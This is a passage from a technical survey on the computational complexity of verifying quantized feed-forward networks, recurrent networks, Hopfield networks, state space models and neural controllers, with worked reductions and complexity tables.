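For the example network, the specification ∀a ∃b ∀c ∃d: y = 1 holds because b = 1 and d = 1 satisfy all three clauses whatever a and c are. If the last quantifier changes to ∀d, the specification fails for the same network and set of inputs. When a = 0, choosing b = 0 leaves a clause unsatisfied if c = 0, and choosing b = 1 leaves a clause unsatisfied if c = d = 0.

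The upper bound comes from the recursive procedure that evaluates TQBF, modified to try every number in the format for each input and to run the network when all inputs are set. At any time, it stores at most one complete input, one partial result for each quantifier and the workspace for a single run.

A specification of this kind describes a game. For example, an attacker might corrupt some sensor readings and an operator might adjust a setting after each corruption, with the network's final output determining the winner. The problem can be PSPACE-complete only if the number of rounds grows with the number of inputs. Each round adds two blocks of quantifiers, one for each player, so with a fixed number k of rounds, the problem stays within level 2k of the polynomial hierarchy, however large the network is.

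## Feed-forward networks whose bit-width is written in binary

The reduction from TQBF in the previous section put all the quantifiers into the specification and kept the numbers at 3 bits. Verification can also be PSPACE-hard with a single "there exists", if the numbers are long enough to hold a whole truth table. The instance must then give each weight in a short form, such as 3 or ½, instead of writing it out at full bit-width, and state the bit-width separately, such as 1,000,000 bits per number. Because the bit-width is written in binary, the network's numbers can be exponentially longer than its description.

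Alsmann and colleagues argue that binary encoding is worth studying for a practical reason: people often train a network in one format and run it on other hardware, with the recommended precision given as an ordinary decimal number. If the network is already on its target hardware, the bit-width corresponds to the size of physical registers, and Alsmann and colleagues consider unary encoding more realistic.

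Designers of bit-vector solvers, which check formulas about fixed-length binary numbers, know the effect of binary encoding well. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere's *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* describes a 138-byte file that encodes the question of whether x + y can differ from y + x when x and y are each a million bits long. Most solvers would turn every bit into a Boolean variable and pass the result to a SAT solver, a method called bit-blasting. For this file, bit-blasting produced a 103-megabyte circuit and then a one-gigabyte formula. Increasing the bit-width to ten million adds only two bytes to the file, but the conversion software could not handle the larger width.

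### One bit for every assignment

Henzinger and colleagues study a problem in which each instance consists of a network, a fixed-point format whose bit-width is written in binary, and a bit-vector specification for the outputs. They prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether some input produces an output that meets the specification, even with no restriction on the network's inputs.

The proof uses the fact that a quantified Boolean formula is true exactly when each "there exists" variable has a suitable truth table, which lists its value for every assignment to the "for all" variables before it. If the formula has $k$ "for all" variables, no table needs more than $2^k$ entries. The reduction stores each table in one $2^k$-bit number, with one bit for each assignment.

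Take the formula "for all x₁ and x₂ there is a y with y = x₁ xor x₂". It has two "for all" variables, so the numbers have four bits:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The columns of the first two rows give all four assignments to x₁ and x₂. The network produces these rows, 0101 and 0011, as constants, while y comes from an input that can be any four-bit number. The specification is the equation y = x₁ xor x₂, applied bit by bit, so it tests the formula under all four assignments at once. The input 0110 satisfies the specification, so the formula is true.

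The truth tables also capture the order of the quantifiers. In "for all x₁ there is a y such that for all x₂, y = x₁ xor x₂", y may depend on x₁ but not on x₂. The truth table of y therefore has only two entries, a and b, which the network copies to give abab. This can be 0000, 0101, 1010 or 1111, but not 0110, the truth table of x₁ xor x₂. No input meets the specification, so the formula is false.

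### Building the constants by shifting

With k "for all" variables, the constants have $2^k$ digits, too many to write into the instance, so the network has to generate them with few neurons. In Henzinger and colleagues' definition, a neuron computes a weighted sum, multiplies it by $2^{-s}$, rounds down and clips the result. Multiplying by $2^{-s}$ and rounding down shifts the number s places to the right, deleting its last s bits. Each neuron has its own s, written in binary in the instance.

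The construction starts from a number whose bits are all 1. This number is an input z, and the specification rules out every other value. Henzinger and colleagues do this by requiring that the first bit of z be 1 and that every 1 be followed by another 1. (The shorter condition NOT z = 0 would also work.) Suppose that u "for all" variables come before $x_i$ in the formula. The constant for $x_i$ must then alternate between $2^u$ zeros and $2^u$ ones, and the network builds it in four steps:

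1. Shift the all-ones number right by $2^u$ places.
2. Separately, shift the all-ones number right by $2^{u+1}$ places.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. This leaves $2^u$ zeros, then $2^u$ ones, then only zeros.
4. For j = 1, 2, …, k − u − 1, shift the current number right by $2^{u+j}$ places and add the shifted copy to the original. Each round doubles the number of blocks.

For x₁ in the example, u = 0. The subtraction is 0111 − 0011 = 0100, and one round of copying gives 0100 + 0001 = 0101. For x₂, u = 1, and the subtraction 0011 − 0000 = 0011 already gives the whole constant.

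The published appendix wrongly gives the shift amount as $2^{2u}$ instead of $2^{u+1}$ in the second step, and as $u + j$ instead of $2^{u+j}$ in the fourth. With the printed amounts, the two shifts for x₁ would be equal, and the subtraction would give 0000. The amounts listed above produce the constants that the proof describes, so the errors do not affect the theorem.

Each "there exists" variable gets its own input. If $u$ "for all" variables come before it, its truth table occupies the first $2^u$ bits of that input. The specification requires the remaining bits to be zero, and the network copies the table by repeated doubling until it fills the number.

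Each round of copying doubles the pattern's length, so the construction needs only about 3k neurons per variable. A formula with 30 "for all" variables needs about 90 neurons per variable, but each number has $2^{30}$ bits, or about a billion. The instance stays short because the bit-width and shift amounts are written in binary, with at most 31 digits each. In unary, the bit-width alone would take about a billion symbols, so the reduction would no longer run in polynomial time.

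### Bit position in place of time

An algorithm can guess the exponentially long input and run the network on it, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. Henzinger and colleagues noted this upper bound and left open the gap between PSPACE and NEXPTIME. Alsmann and colleagues lowered the upper bound to PSPACE for fixed-point formats with an algorithm that never stores a complete number.

Their method resembles column addition on paper, where one works from right to left and remembers only the carry. Take a neuron that computes y = 3x for x = 00110, which is 6:

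| Bit of x, from the right | 3 × bit + old carry | Bit of y | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from bottom to top, the bits of y are 10010, which is 18. The carry never exceeds 2, even if x has a billion bits. For a neuron with several inputs, the largest possible carry depends on the number of inputs and the size of the weights, but not on the length of the numbers.

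The complete procedure is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time. At each step, it reads one bit of every input and output. It works through the layers in order, since a neuron's output bit is an input bit for the next layer, and it keeps one carry for each neuron. The ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero, so even the first output bit depends on the sign bit, which comes last. The automaton therefore guesses at the start which neurons have positive sums and checks the guesses when it reaches the sign bits. It handles rounding in the same way.

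The specification adds only one bit of memory per equation, which records whether the two sides have agreed so far. One bit is enough because AND, OR and NOT act on each bit position separately, so the automaton can evaluate both sides at the current position.

For billion-bit numbers, the automaton stores a 31-bit position counter, one bit per equation and a modest amount of data per neuron. It can guess each input bit when needed and then discard it. Some input violates the specification exactly when the automaton can reach an accepting state. This is a reachability problem in a succinct transition system, so it is in PSPACE.

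Each time step corresponds to one bit position instead of one layer, and a state contains a little information about every layer at that position instead of all the bits of one layer. A feed-forward network has no loop that could run for $2^k$ steps, but its numbers can be $2^k$ bits long, so going through them one bit position at a time can also take $2^k$ steps.

### Results for each number format

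Alsmann and colleagues obtain the following classification:

| Number format | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Any format, bit-width in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, bit-width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, constant exponent width, precision in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, both widths in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

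The last two rows differ because of how floating-point numbers are added. A floating-point number consists of a string of digits, called the mantissa, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. To add two numbers with different exponents, the hardware shifts the mantissa of the smaller one to line up the digits. The automaton has to store the bits within this shift. If the exponent always has 8 bits, the shift is at most 255 places, a constant. This assumption is realistic, since the common formats bf16 and fp32 both have 8-bit exponents and differ only in precision. If the exponent width is also part of the instance, the shift can be exponentially long, and the automaton would need an exponentially large buffer. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the problem is then NEXPTIME-complete.

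The NP results for linear specifications with binary bit-widths need a better proof. The published argument relies on the theorem that every solvable linear program has a short solution. That theorem applies to exact arithmetic and does not cover inputs that violate the specification only because of rounding. For example, suppose a network computes relu(x/2) in a format with f binary digits after the point, rounding down, and the specification has input condition x > 0 and forbidden output 0. The only positive input for which the quantized network outputs 0 is $2^{-f}$, the smallest positive number in the format, while in exact arithmetic no positive input gives 0.

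Written as a fraction, this input has a denominator with f + 1 binary digits, exponentially more than are needed to write f in binary. The expression "2 to the power −f" is short, so the example does not refute the theorem. But a complete proof would have to show that every unsafe network has a violating input with a short description of this kind. This issue does not affect the unary row of the table.

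### The dispute over the source of hardness

Henzinger and colleagues note that deciding whether a bit-vector specification can be satisfied is only NP-complete, even with bit-widths written in binary, and conclude that the additional hardness "really comes from the quantized neural networks". They also suggest that the theorem helps explain why verifiers for quantized networks handle much smaller networks than verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

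Alsmann and colleagues disagree, writing that the increase from NP to PSPACE "is not due to quantisation". They attribute it to the richer specification language, since the complexity falls back to NP when the specification is linear. They also complain that the earlier result, which is only a lower bound and does not cover linear specifications, is widely misunderstood. Henzinger and colleagues had acknowledged the second limitation themselves, noting that their logic is more expressive than the specifications people usually want to verify, which are combinations of linear inequalities.

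Each side shows that the problem becomes easier when one ingredient is removed. This shows that the ingredient is necessary for the hardness, but not that it is sufficient. The binary encoding of the bit-width is a third ingredient, because the problem is in NP for both kinds of specification when the bit-width is written in unary. The PSPACE-hardness proof needs numbers with exponentially many bits, a specification that can test all the bits at once, and a network that moves information from one bit position to another.

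A linear specification lacks the second ingredient. It can compare a billion-bit number with another, but it cannot apply a Boolean formula to each bit position separately. A bit-vector specification without a network lacks the third ingredient, because AND, OR and NOT never combine bits from different positions.

The theorem therefore does not explain why verifiers for quantized networks lag behind. They work on networks with small bit-widths (6 bits in Henzinger and colleagues' experiments), and at any fixed bit-width the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. The lag must have other causes, such as the extra work of encoding rounding and clipping for a solver.

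### Bit-vector logic with and without shifts

Research on bit-vector solvers had already isolated the role of communication between bit positions. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere (2013), in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, started from a logic with only bitwise operations and equality, and examined what happens to satisfiability when shifts are added. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2015), in *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, extended the classification to most of the operations that solvers support. With bit-widths in binary, the results are:

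| Operations added to bitwise logic and equality | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| None, or comparisons such as x < y, or reading a single bit at a stated position | NP-complete |
| Shift by one place, addition, or multiplication by a constant | PSPACE-complete |
| Shift by any constant, cutting out or joining blocks of bits, or multiplication of two variables | NEXPTIME-complete |

In the first row, long numbers make no difference. Suppose a formula consists of ten equations and inequations between million-bit terms, and some assignment satisfies it. Unequal terms differ in at least one position, so we can pick one such position for each inequation and delete all other positions. The resulting assignment has at most ten bits per variable and still satisfies the formula. This works only because the deleted positions do not affect the remaining ones.

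Once a formula can shift by one place, neighbouring bits can affect each other, and the effects can travel the whole length of a number. A formula in the second row can force its variables to record the run of a binary counter. For two variables U₀ and U₁ of four bits, the conditions are

$$\mathrm{NOT}\,U_0 = U_0 \ll 1,\qquad U_0 \;\mathrm{xor}\; U_1 = U_1 \ll 1,$$

where "≪ 1" means a shift one place to the left, with a 0 filling the gap. The only solution is U₀ = 0101 and U₁ = 0011. Read position by position from the left, these give the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. In general, k variables of $2^k$ bits each record a full run of a k-bit counter, and the formula needs only one equation per variable to enforce it. These are also the constants that Henzinger and colleagues' network builds with long shifts.

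Addition belongs in the same row as a left shift by one place because each can be expressed using the other. Adding x to itself shifts x one place to the left, and a formula can describe an addition by introducing a variable for the carries and requiring each carry to move one place to the left. Multiplication by a constant reduces to a short series of doublings and additions.

These results also suggest a different kind of solver. Kovásznai and colleagues point out that formulas in the second row translate into small sequential circuits, which hardware model checkers can analyse without expanding every number into separate bits. Alsmann and colleagues similarly propose trying their automaton construction as a basis for verifying quantized networks.

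### How the two papers count size

Henzinger and colleagues' lower bound and Alsmann and colleagues' upper bound apply to slightly different problems, because the two papers measure the size of a network differently. Henzinger and colleagues give each neuron a shift amount written in binary, so a shift by $2^{29}$ places adds only 30 digits to the instance. Alsmann and colleagues write each weight as a fraction with its numerator and denominator in binary. The same shift then requires a weight of $1/2^{2^{29}}$, whose denominator has more than half a billion digits. Under this measure, the reduction from TQBF produces exponentially long instances and no longer proves hardness.

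#### Repairing the lower bound

Fröhlich and colleagues' reduction repairs the proof because it needs only shifts by one place. It orders the truth tables differently, with the innermost "for all" variable changing fastest from one bit to the next. A "there exists" variable depends only on the "for all" variables before it, so its value can change from one bit to the next only when one of those variables does. The formula can enforce this by comparing neighbouring bits.

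In the earlier example with y between x₁ and x₂, the constants are now 0011 for x₁ and 0101 for x₂, and the table for y must have the form aabb. The required value is again 0110, which does not have this form, so the formula is still false. In the original layout, the table had the form abab, and the construction had to copy a block from one half of the number to the other, which takes exponentially long shifts for larger formulas.

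A neuron with weight 2 shifts its input one place to the left. The format needs a spare top bit to hold the overflow, and the specification can mask that bit out. Verification is therefore PSPACE-hard even with very small weights, and the proof does not involve rounding. In floating-point arithmetic, doubling a number changes the exponent but not the mantissa, but adding a larger constant makes the shift visible in the mantissa. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, the mantissa digits of 4 + 2x are those of 4 + x moved one place to the left.

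#### Long shifts and the upper bound

The problem is harder under Henzinger and colleagues' measure than their theorem indicates. Their neurons can shift by any constant, the operation that makes satisfiability NEXPTIME-complete in the third row of the logic table. Kovásznai and colleagues proved that this satisfiability problem is NEXPTIME-hard by a reduction from dependency quantified Boolean formulas. In these formulas, each "there exists" variable has its own list of the "for all" variables it may depend on. For example, y might depend only on x₁ and z only on x₂, which no ordinary order of quantifiers can express.

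In the four-bit layout with x₁ = 0101 and x₂ = 0011, the table for y must have the form abab and the table for z the form ccdd. The formula enforces this by comparing bits of y two places apart and bits of z one place apart. With more variables, the distances are 1, 2, 4, …, $2^{k-1}$.

A small network is enough for this reduction. It takes each truth table as an input and produces an unchanged copy and one shifted copy for every distance, with a separate output for each copy. The specification performs the comparisons with bitwise operations. Verification with binary shift amounts is therefore NEXPTIME-hard, and Henzinger and colleagues' NEXPTIME upper bound makes it NEXPTIME-complete.

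This does not contradict the automaton construction, because that construction cannot handle such networks. To compare bits that are $2^{29}$ places apart, an automaton that reads from right to left would have to store all the bits in between. Aligning floating-point numbers causes the same difficulty, which gives some reason to expect a NEXPTIME lower bound for general floating-point formats too.

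Weights that look short can also produce long shifts. The binary expansion of ⅓ never ends, so a format with f digits after the point stores an f-digit approximation. With three decimal digits after the point, for example, ⅓ becomes 0.333. If x = 5,000, then 0.333 × x = 1,665, and three times this is 4,995. Subtracting it from x leaves 5, which is x shifted by three digits. In binary, the weights 1, ⅓ and −3 likewise shift a number by about f places, apart from a small rounding error in the last bits.

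The carries in the automaton no longer suffice for such a network, because f can be exponentially large. Alsmann and colleagues show how to compute any single digit of a stored weight quickly, but multiplying by a weight with exponentially many digits combines bits that are far apart. Shifts by one place and by f places are together enough for NEXPTIME-hardness, because a specification can use them to treat a number about f² bits long as a square grid and compare each cell with its neighbours. Deciding whether tiles with matching edges can fill a grid of exponential size is a standard NEXPTIME-complete problem. Unless PSPACE = NEXPTIME, the PSPACE upper bound therefore requires weights with short binary expansions, like 3 or ¾, a condition that the theorem does not state.

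All of these differences depend on bit-widths that grow much faster than the rest of the instance. Kovásznai and colleagues consider families of formulas whose bit-widths and shift amounts are at most polynomial in the number of bit-widths and shift amounts in each formula. They show that rewriting these values in unary makes the formulas only polynomially longer, so satisfiability is in NP for every operation in the table. Verifying feed-forward networks is also in NP if the bit-width is at most polynomial in the size of the network, whichever of the two size measures applies.

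## Recurrent networks and controllers that run in a loop

A recurrent network applies the same layers at every step, computing a new hidden state (a list of numbers) from the old one and the next input. It can therefore run for far more steps than it has layers, unlike a feed-forward network. A neural controller that steers a vehicle forms a similar loop, with the vehicle's position and speed as the state.

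### A quantized network with memory

Let N be the feed-forward network, or block, that a recurrent network runs at every step. With h for the hidden state and x for the input,

$$h_t=N(h_{t-1},x_t).$$

If the state of a quantized recurrent network consists of d numbers of b bits each, the network has at most $2^{db}$ states. A state of 128 8-bit numbers fits in 128 bytes but has $2^{1024}$ possible values. The network's weights determine which states can follow which, so the network is a succinct transition system.

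An instance of the reachability problem consists of the block, with its bit-width in unary, and two linear conditions, one for the initial states and one for the bad states. The answer is "yes" if some initial state and some input sequence of any length lead to a bad state. The guessing algorithm for the binary counter works here too, but it guesses an initial state, then at each step guesses an input and runs the block to get the next state. It can stop after $2^{db}$ steps. The algorithm needs about $2db$ bits for the state and the step count, or 256 bytes in the example, plus working memory for one run of the block. By Savitch's theorem, the problem is in PSPACE.

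For the lower bound, the block has to imitate an arbitrary Boolean circuit, and the 3-bit ReLU gates from the feed-forward reduction are enough for this. Take the binary counter again. If $x_i$ is its i-th bit, counted from the lowest, and $c_i$ is the carry into that bit, with $c_1=1$, then one step of the counter is

$$x_i'=\mathrm{relu}(x_i-c_i)+\mathrm{relu}(c_i-x_i),\qquad c_{i+1}=\mathrm{relu}(x_i+c_i-1).$$

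The first formula gives 1 exactly when $x_i$ and $c_i$ differ, so it flips the bit when a carry arrives. The second is the AND gate. A 64-bit counter needs three of these neurons per bit, 192 in all, plus some that only copy values from one layer to the next. The counter takes $2^{64}-1$ steps to go from all zeros to all ones.

Every problem in PSPACE reduces to reachability for quantized recurrent networks. A small circuit computes one step of any computation that uses polynomial memory, and the block replaces each gate of this circuit with ReLU neurons. The initial condition sets the memory to the problem's input, and a state is bad if the cell that signals acceptance contains a 1. Reachability is therefore PSPACE-complete for these networks, even with 3-bit numbers, a single initial state and no external input.

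Suppose the instance also gives a horizon T, and only paths of at most T steps count. If T is in unary, we can write out T copies of the block and obtain an ordinary feed-forward verification problem, which is NP-complete. Šíma (2008), in *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*, traces this unrolling to a 1972 result by Savage that s neurons running for t steps can be converted into a feed-forward network of s·t neurons. If T is in binary, the problem is PSPACE-complete again, because T can be as large as the number of states. The horizon matters more in exact arithmetic. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that reachability is then NP-complete with a unary horizon, NEXPTIME-complete with a binary one and undecidable with none.

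### Threshold neurons and Hopfield networks

PSPACE-completeness results for recurrent networks long predate quantized deep learning, because early theorists often studied neurons with one-bit outputs. Such a threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. According to Šíma's tutorial, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a network of binary neurons ever comes to rest from a given start, a result he credits to Floréen and Orponen (1994), who wrote the survey *Complexity Issues in Discrete Hopfield Networks*. Deciding whether the network has any resting state is only NP-complete. This problem is in NP because a proposed resting state can be checked with one update, without simulating the path to it, which may be exponentially long.

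In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) study a problem motivated by neuroscience. Biologists silence groups of neurons to find out which ones a behaviour depends on, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In their model, one designated neuron fires at time 0, and every neuron then updates at each time step. Deciding whether the output neuron ever fires is PSPACE-complete, even if all weights come from a fixed set of small integers and no neuron has more than six connections. Finding the neurons that are individually indispensable is therefore also PSPACE-hard. They attribute the hardness to loops in the circuit, since a circuit without loops can be simulated in polynomial time.

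A finite automaton can recognize anything that one of these networks can. Kleene proved this for binary neurons in 1956, and Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, cite a similar result for ReLU networks of finite precision. The difficulty comes from the size of the automaton, which can have $2^n$ states for n binary neurons.

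#### Networks that always settle

In a Hopfield network, the connection from neuron i to neuron j has the same weight as the one from j to i. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that such a network has an energy, a weighted sum over pairs of active neurons. If the neurons update one at a time and none has a negative connection to itself, every change of state lowers the energy, so the network always settles. Its behaviour can still be hard to predict. *The Computational Power of Discrete Hopfield Nets with Hidden Units* (Orponen, 1996) proves that Hopfield networks of polynomial size compute exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an extra hint of polynomial length for each input length, which is needed because the theorem allows a separate network for each length.

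*Some Afterthoughts on Hopfield Networks* (Šíma, Orponen and Antti-Poika, 1999) gives a compact version of the construction, which builds a Hopfield network from any network that eventually settles. It uses three neurons for each original one. The first computes the neuron's new value, the second holds a copy, and the third stores the old value. Because symmetric connections carry signals both ways, a clock switches the three groups of neurons on and off in a four-step cycle to make the signals travel in the right direction. The clock is itself a Hopfield network, a binary counter that runs for exponentially many steps before it settles.

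The clock needs weights that grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If the weights are at most polynomial in size, Orponen's class drops from PSPACE/poly to P/poly, which is polynomial time with polynomial-length advice. With 1,000 binary neurons and 8-bit integer weights, the absolute values of all weights add up to at most 128 million, and the network settles after at most on the order of that many changes. Simulating it until it settles therefore takes polynomial time, even though it has $2^{1000}$ states. For Hopfield networks that have a fixed weight format and update one neuron at a time in a fixed order, reachability is thus solvable in polynomial time from a given start state, and is in NP if the start state is not specified.

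### State space models

State space models process text or other sequences with recurrences that are linear in the hidden state. Mamba is a well-known example, and designers have proposed such models as an alternative to transformers. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, define a layer by

$$h_t=G(x_t)\,h_{t-1}+u(x_t),\qquad z_t=\varphi(h_t,x_t).$$

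Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at position t, $G(x_t)$ is a matrix called the gate, and φ is a small feed-forward network. The outputs $z_t$ become the inputs of the next layer. In a time-invariant model, the gate is the same at every position. In a diagonal gated model such as Mamba, the gate may depend on the input, but its entries off the diagonal are zero, so each number in the state has its own multiplier.

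The decision problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether a given model outputs 1 at the last position of at least one word. Many safety questions take this form. For example, a filter that should reject every message containing a suspicious symbol fails if and only if it accepts some message containing one.

The circuit construction for recurrent blocks does not carry over to quantized state space models, because values pass only from lower layers to higher ones and the top layer's result cannot return to the bottom. Alsmann and Lange cite a proof by Merrill and colleagues that these models recognize only languages in TC⁰, the class that threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can recognize. Satisfiability is nevertheless PSPACE-complete for diagonal gated models at every constant bit-width of six or more.

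#### The upper bound

Take a model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number. Its complete hidden state has Ldb bits. If a state recurs on an accepted word, we can cut out the stretch between the two positions, as with any path that repeats a state. Alsmann and Lange conclude that the shortest accepted word has length at most $2^{2Ldb}$. (The factor 2 in the exponent is generous, but it does not affect the result.)

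A program can therefore guess a word symbol by symbol, storing only the current state and a count of the symbols so far. With 24 layers of 1,000 8-bit numbers each, the state takes 24 kilobytes and the counter takes 48 kilobytes, even though the word might have $2^{384{,}000}$ symbols.

### From temporal formulas to layers

For the lower bound, Alsmann and Lange translate each LTL formula into a state space model that accepts a word exactly when the formula is true of it. This is the most direct transfer of the temporal-logic theorem to neural networks. They use a version of LTL that describes finite sequences, called traces, instead of infinite paths. Its operators have their usual meaning, except that X p is false at the last position because no position follows it. Satisfiability for this version is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the infinite version that Sistla and Clarke studied.

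A formula looks ahead, but a recurrence only remembers what has gone by. The model therefore reads the trace backwards, from the last position to the first, so that the future of each position has already passed through the network. Each subformula has its own slot in the vectors, and the layers fill the slots in order, starting with the smallest subformulas:

- A basic fact p is part of the input, and a layer copies it.
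- For ¬p, a layer computes 1 − p.
- For p ∧ q, it computes relu(p + q − 1), the same AND gate as before.
- X p takes two layers, one to copy p and one to recall its value at the previous step.
- p U q takes one layer with a gate that depends on the input.

The formula p U (q ∧ X p), for example, has five subformulas, including p and q. Only X p starts with "next". The formula's model has six layers, and its vectors have eight entries: two for the basic facts, five for the subformulas and one for the constant 1.

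#### The "next" layer

To recall the previous bit, the layer computes

$$h_t=\tfrac14h_{t-1}+p_t.$$

Dividing by 4 moves the stored number two binary places to the right. The current bit is then in front of the binary point, and the previous one is in the second place after it. If the layer reads 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored values are 1, 0.25, 1.0625 and about 1.27. There are four cases:

| Current bit | Previous bit | Stored value lies between |
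|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 9/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 and 3/2 |

The ranges don't touch, so a small ReLU network can read off the previous bit. The gap between them also leaves room for rounding errors. These errors only affect older bits that the layer no longer needs, so six bits are enough for a trace of any length.

#### The "until" layer on a five-step trace

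The formula p U q is true at a position if q is true there, or if p is true there and p U q is true at the next position. Read backwards, this becomes a recurrence with p as the gate:

$$h_t=p_t\,h_{t-1}+q_t,\qquad \text{output}=\min(1,h_t).$$

When q holds, the layer adds 1. As long as p holds, the gate keeps the stored value, and when p fails, the gate erases it. Consider a trace of five positions in which p holds at positions 1 to 4 and q at positions 3 and 4:

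| Step | Position read | p | q | Stored value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 |

The last output is 1, so p U q holds at position 1 and the model accepts. If p failed at position 2, the stored value would drop to 0 in step 4 and stay there, so the model would reject.

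In step 3, the stored value exceeds 1 because the minimum applies only to the output. The largest number in a 6-bit format with four binary places is 1.9375, so clipping stores that instead of 2, and the output is still 1. If the format wraps around, the layer stores −2 and the output is wrong. The proof therefore needs either clipping or a slightly different gate. If an earlier layer computes p ∧ ¬q and the "until" layer uses this as its gate, the stored value is always 0 or 1, and the construction works with either clipping or wraparound.

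Alsmann and Lange count the size of the alphabet as part of the model's size. Each symbol specifies which basic facts hold at a position, so n facts give $2^n$ symbols, and a formula with many basic facts would produce an exponentially large model. But PSPACE-hardness needs only a fixed number of basic facts. In the formula that describes a computer's memory snapshots, each position holds one cell, and a fixed computer has only a fixed set of possible cell contents.

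A model this weak is enough to make the problem hard because the snapshots in an accepted word form a complete record of a computation, which the model only has to check. It is hard to determine whether a correct record exists when the shortest one may be exponentially long.

### Other kinds of state space model

Alsmann and Lange also vary the gate, the precision and the length of the input:

| Setting | Time-invariant gate | Diagonal gate |
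|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | undecidable | undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant bit-width | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |
| Bit-width in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
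| Bit-width in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The undecidability proofs use a machine with two counters, which can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. This machine can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it halts. The input word lists the machine's states and actions. One layer adds up the counters, another compares each state with the previous one, and a third adds up the errors. No counter exceeds n after n steps, so precision that grows to about log n bits is enough for undecidability. Twenty bits cover a million steps, but no fixed format covers every length.

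If the length limit is given in unary, the word itself is a short witness, so the problem is in NP. NP-hardness follows by a reduction from 0–1 integer programming. The word lists the variables equal to 1, and the recurrence adds the corresponding columns of the matrix. The sums grow with the instance, so this proof works only when the bit-width is part of the input, not when it is constant.

#### Time-invariant models

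Only the "until" layer needs a gate that depends on the input. Alsmann and Lange leave open whether time-invariant models, which lack such gates, are easier to verify. If the arithmetic clips, they are not. A layer for "eventually p" can use a gate fixed at 1:

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+p_t,\qquad \text{output}=\min(1,h_t).$$

The stored value counts the positions where p has held. When it reaches the largest number in the format, it stays there, so it never returns to zero. The "next" layer already has a constant gate of ¼. Since LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete with only "next" and "eventually", time-invariant models are PSPACE-complete at six bits too. With wrap-around, the count can return to zero and the argument fails. In exact arithmetic the count never overflows, so the same layer also raises the lower bound for binary length limits from NP-hard to PSPACE-hard.

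#### Bit-widths in binary

If the bit-width is written in binary, a single hidden state can be exponentially longer than the model's description, which leads to the EXPSPACE upper bound. Alsmann and Lange write that a matching lower bound "does not seem to be an easy task", because only the bit-width is encoded succinctly. For diagonal gated models with fixed-point numbers, however, one can prove the lower bound by storing a computer's memory inside a number.

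A number can encode a stack of symbols as base-4 digits after the point, using only the digits 1 and 3. To push a digit, the layer divides the number by 4 and adds a quarter of the digit. To pop it, the layer multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit. Both are linear operations whose multiplier depends only on the current input symbol, so a diagonal gate can perform them. If the digit to pop, as given by the input word, is not the top one, or if the stack is empty, the result is negative or at least 2. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 1, so a few ReLU neurons can detect the error.

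Two such stacks, one for each side of the current cell, make up a memory tape. A number with $2^k$ bits after the point can hold $2^{k-1}$ digits. The word lists the steps of an exponential-memory computation. One layer stores the stacks, another checks the order of the steps, and a third records whether any error has occurred. Satisfiability is therefore EXPSPACE-hard even for networks with a few layers and, with Alsmann and Lange's upper bound, EXPSPACE-complete. For feed-forward networks with bit-widths written in binary and the same kind of weights, the problem stays in PSPACE, because these networks do not have to carry an exponentially long number from one time step to the next.

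### A controller and its plant

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system under control, such as a car or an infusion pump. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, describe the loop with two equations. The network N reads the plant's state x and computes a command u, and the plant P then moves to a new state:

$$u_k=N(x_{k-1}),\qquad x_k=P(x_{k-1},u_k).$$

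Reachability is undecidable in exact arithmetic, even for a plant that only adopts the command as its new state. The proof uses a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights. The three state values are the line number and the two counters of a two-counter machine. One can search for a violation by following the loop for more and more steps, but if the system is safe, the search may never end.

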